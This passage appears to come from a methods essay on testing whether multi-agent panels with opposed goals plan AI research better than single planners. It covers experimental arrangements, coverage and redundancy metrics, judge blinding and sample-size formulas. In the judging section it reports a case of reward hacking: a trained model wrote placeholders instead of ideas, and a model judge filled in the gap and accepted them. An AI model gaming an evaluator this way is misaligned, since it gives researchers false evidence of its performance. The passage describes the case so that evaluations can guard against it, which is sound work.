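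Debate also helped in a task with checkable answers. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) used a panel to decide whether a generated idea matched the main idea of a published paper. They tested it on 177 examples labelled by seven experts. When a single model call accepted an idea as a match, it was right 85 per cent of the time. This rose to 90.6 per cent with one analyst, and to 100 per cent with two analysts who debated before an evaluator decided. However, the researchers tried more than fifty prompts while developing the panel on the same 177 examples, so the 100 per cent figure is probably optimistic. They also didn't give the analysts opposed goals.

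### The missing experiment

An experiment on opposition has to separate the effect of the goals from the effects of extra agents, longer instructions and more computation. It could give the same research problems to five arrangements:

| Arrangement | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Single planner | Writes one plan |
| Single planner with the panel's budget | Writes several plans in separate sessions, then merges them |
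| One agent voicing all roles | Argues for each goal in turn within one session, then merges the arguments into a plan |
| Panel with one goal | Several agents draft separately, criticise one another and revise, all aiming for the best overall plan |
| Panel with opposed goals | Follows the same procedure, but each agent has its own goal |

Each useful comparison changes as little as possible:

| Comparison | What it isolates |
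|---|---|
| Single planner with the panel's budget against the single planner | More computation |
| One agent voicing all roles against the single planner with the panel's budget | Instructions to argue from several sides |
| Panel with one goal against the single planner with the panel's budget | Exchange between agents |
| Panel with opposed goals against one agent voicing all roles | Separate sessions, given the same goals |
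| Panel with opposed goals against the panel with one goal | The difference in goals |

To decide whether to use a panel at all, a designer should compare the opposed-goal panel with the single planner on the same budget. If the panel does better, comparing it with the one-goal panel shows whether the opposed goals were the reason.

Differences in the instructions can easily spoil that comparison. In the worked example about filtered outputs, the three opposed agents' briefs mention realistic answers, clean comparisons and false improvements. If the agents on the one-goal panel are told only to "write the best plan", they get fewer ideas about what to look for, so their shared brief should list all three concerns and ask every agent to balance them. The researchers should also spend equal time improving the prompts for each arrangement, using practice problems that do not appear in the test.

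The opposed panel could beat the one-goal panel because its agents have different goals, even if the conflict between those goals didn't help. To check, researchers could add a panel whose agents have different goals that don't conflict, with each planning a different part of the project, such as the data, the training or the evaluation. Another inexpensive test is to send the opposed agents' first drafts straight to the synthesiser, skipping their exchange. If the resulting plans are just as good, the exchange added nothing.

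The budgets do not have to match exactly. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends deciding before seeing any results which resources to match, such as tokens, money, running time and tool calls. The panel can be credited with a gain only if the single planner used at least as much of each resource, and a gain can be ruled out only if the single planner used no more than the panel. Suppose a panel uses 300,000 tokens and the single planner uses 330,000. Extra tokens can't explain a win by the panel, but they might explain a win by the single planner. For research planning, the number of literature searches should also match, because three agents with ten searches each may find papers that one agent with ten searches misses.

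### Measuring a decomposition

The experiment does not need to produce whole papers. pAI/MSc, for example, saves its decomposition in a separate file before the technical work begins, so researchers could stop the run there and compare the files.

**Coverage** is the share of the sub-problems on an expert's list that the plan includes. At least two experts should write their lists separately, before they see any plans. If the lists have few sub-problems in common, the problem has too many reasonable decompositions for any one list to serve as an answer key. The experts should also review any sub-problem in a plan that none of them listed, because a good panel may think of something they missed.

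The answer must not be in the models' training data. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) covers 100 narrow research areas in five disciplines, with target papers published after the training cutoffs of nearly all the tested models. An expert could work backwards from similar recent papers, though published papers usually leave out failed approaches. The agents' search tools must also exclude the target paper.

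A plan that lists more sub-problems will tend to cover more of those on an expert's list. If the expert lists ten, a plan that includes seven of them among its twenty is not obviously better than one that includes six among its eight. All the arrangements should therefore have the same maximum number of sub-problems.

**Redundancy** is the share of sub-problems that repeat another one, and it depends heavily on what counts as a repeat. In *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the first cause in the chain of events behind each biological hypothesis, which made it a different explanation under the study's definition. Comparing the wording never detected the difference. Comparing embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as numbers, detected it in 8 per cent of pairs. A model judge detected it in 83 per cent with the researchers' usual criteria,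 96 per cent when told to check the explanation step by step, and 38 per cent without criteria. For research plans, a workable rule is that two sub-problems are the same if one result would answer both.

A plan has a **missed dependency** when it does not say that one step needs the result of another. A plan for the worked example could include the accuracy check on the filtered answers but schedule it after the training. That plan would get full marks for coverage and could still waste twelve training runs. Experts can mark the dependencies they consider necessary and note how serious it would be to get each one wrong.

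**Upheld objections** are those that changed the plan and later proved right. Counting the objections that an agent accepts is not enough to show that the opposition helped. Byun and colleagues studied a hypothesis-generating system in which the proposing agent conceded 61 per cent of the critics' 332 demands, but the researchers could not tell whether this improved the hypotheses.

They did find that criticism made the results much less predictable. When they reran the system from the same opening hypotheses without criticism, it always reached the same explanations. With one round of criticism, 58 to 76 per cent of the matched explanations differed between reruns. After allowing for this variation, the first round of criticism changed the explanations by 34.5 percentage points, while going from one round to five added only 1.3 points. A plan that changes after an objection may therefore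 have changed partly by chance.

To find out whether the changes improved the plan, someone who doesn't know which agent raised an objection should check it against a source, a calculation or the eventual results. Suppose 20 objections lead to eight changes, of which five prove right and three make the plan worse. The record should include all eight changes and a sample of the 12 rejected objections, in case the synthesiser dismissed good ones. This measure is mainly for comparing panels, because a single planner may revise its plan without writing down any objections.

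**Results of the executed plan** are the most convincing measure, but obtaining them takes the most resources. According to Kong and colleagues, ideas that look promising often weaken once somebody implements them. The same agent or team should carry out every plan, without knowing which arrangement produced it. A plan should count as successful if the project answered its question within the budget, whether or not the hypothesis was true. For example, a plan succeeds if a small early check shows that the filter does not work and the team stops there.

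### Keeping the judges blind

Experts have limited time, so a model will probably do some of the judging. Kong and colleagues describe tests in which model judges overrated flawed proposals and novel-sounding ideas that later had little impact. Overrating every plan equally does little harm to a comparison. Bias matters more when the judge gives higher scores to a style that one arrangement produces more often. A panel with opposed goals will probably write more caveats, rebuttals and extra tests than a single planner, and a judge may score its plans higher for these even when they add nothing.

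Judges may also favor proposals that cite familiar work. In the ablation by Ma and colleagues, the version that relied on the model's memory cited fewer and older papers than the full system, yet its average score was almost the same. The researchers suspect that the judge found that version's proposals easier to follow because the cited work was already familiar.

Salimi and colleagues trained a model to generate ideas that a judge would accept, and the model learned to write placeholders such as "... the answer part ..." where the idea should have been. The judge, which could also see the published abstract, filled in the missing idea and accepted it. A judge given an expert's list of sub-problems could similarly read one into a vague plan. The instructions should therefore require the judge to quote the words in the plan that cover each item.

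Before the plans are judged, a separate model should rewrite them all in the same format and to the same maximum length, without agent names or references to a debate. Ma and colleagues also used a common final rewrite. Software should check that each rewrite keeps every sub-problem. The judge should come from a different model family than the planners and compare each pair of plans in both orders. When Byun and colleagues swapped the order of two hypotheses, the judge changed 5.6 per cent of its verdicts. Asking the judge to guess which arrangement wrote each plan can test the blinding, which has failed if the guesses are much better than chance.

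People should judge a sample of the same plans. Two researchers ranked proposals on ten topics for Ma and colleagues. They agreed in only 44 per cent of comparisons, mostly because one saw a tie where the other had a preference, and they preferred opposite proposals in 10 per cent. The model judges and the researchers preferred opposite proposals about as rarely, in 7 to 10 per cent. This supports using those judges, but the researchers compared the full system only with other systems, not with the single-agent version from the ablation.

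### How many problems the test needs

Suppose opposed goals really raise the acceptance rate from 10 to 30 per cent, as the ablation by Liu and colleagues might suggest. A standard formula gives the number of topics that each arrangement needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent significance level:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

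Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two acceptance rates and $\bar p$ is their average. With rates of 0.3 and 0.1, the numerator is about 2.46 and the denominator is 0.04, so each arrangement needs 62 topics. Fisher's exact test is more conservative and needs about 72 per arrangement. With ten topics per arrangement, Fisher's test would detect the difference only about 6 per cent of the time.

Giving every arrangement the same topics can reduce the number of topics needed. If the better arrangement succeeds on every topic where the other does, about 37 topics are enough. If success with one arrangement is unrelated to success with the other, the test still needs about 64.

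Repeating runs on the same topics does not replace testing more topics. *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect* (2026) describes a test of six versions of a hypothesis-generating system, with 180 planned runs on only two problems, desalination and a deadlocked parliament, and notes that these runs do not amount to 180 independent problems. Researchers should average the repeated runs for each problem before comparing the arrangements.

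The difference between opposed goals and a shared goal is probably smaller than the difference between debate and no debate. Distinguishing an acceptance rate of 30 per cent from one of 20 per cent takes nearly 300 topics per arrangement. Acceptance is an inefficient measure because a paper that scores 4.9 counts the same as one that scores 1. Coverage uses more of the information. If the difference in coverage between two arrangements has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across problems, about 32 shared problems are enough to detect an average difference of 10 points.

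The computation is affordable. Liu and colleagues estimate that a run costs roughly 3 to 15 dollars, so running five arrangements once on each of 62 topics would cost about 900 to 4,700 dollars, even if every run produced a complete paper. Expert time is the larger expense. At half an hour per plan, marking all 310 plans would take 155 hours.

A small team could compare only the panel with opposed goals and the single planner with the same budget. If the team measured coverage on 32 problems, an expert would need 32 hours to mark the 64 plans, plus time to write the lists. If the panel did better, the team would have a good reason to use it, but would not know whether the opposed goals were the cause.
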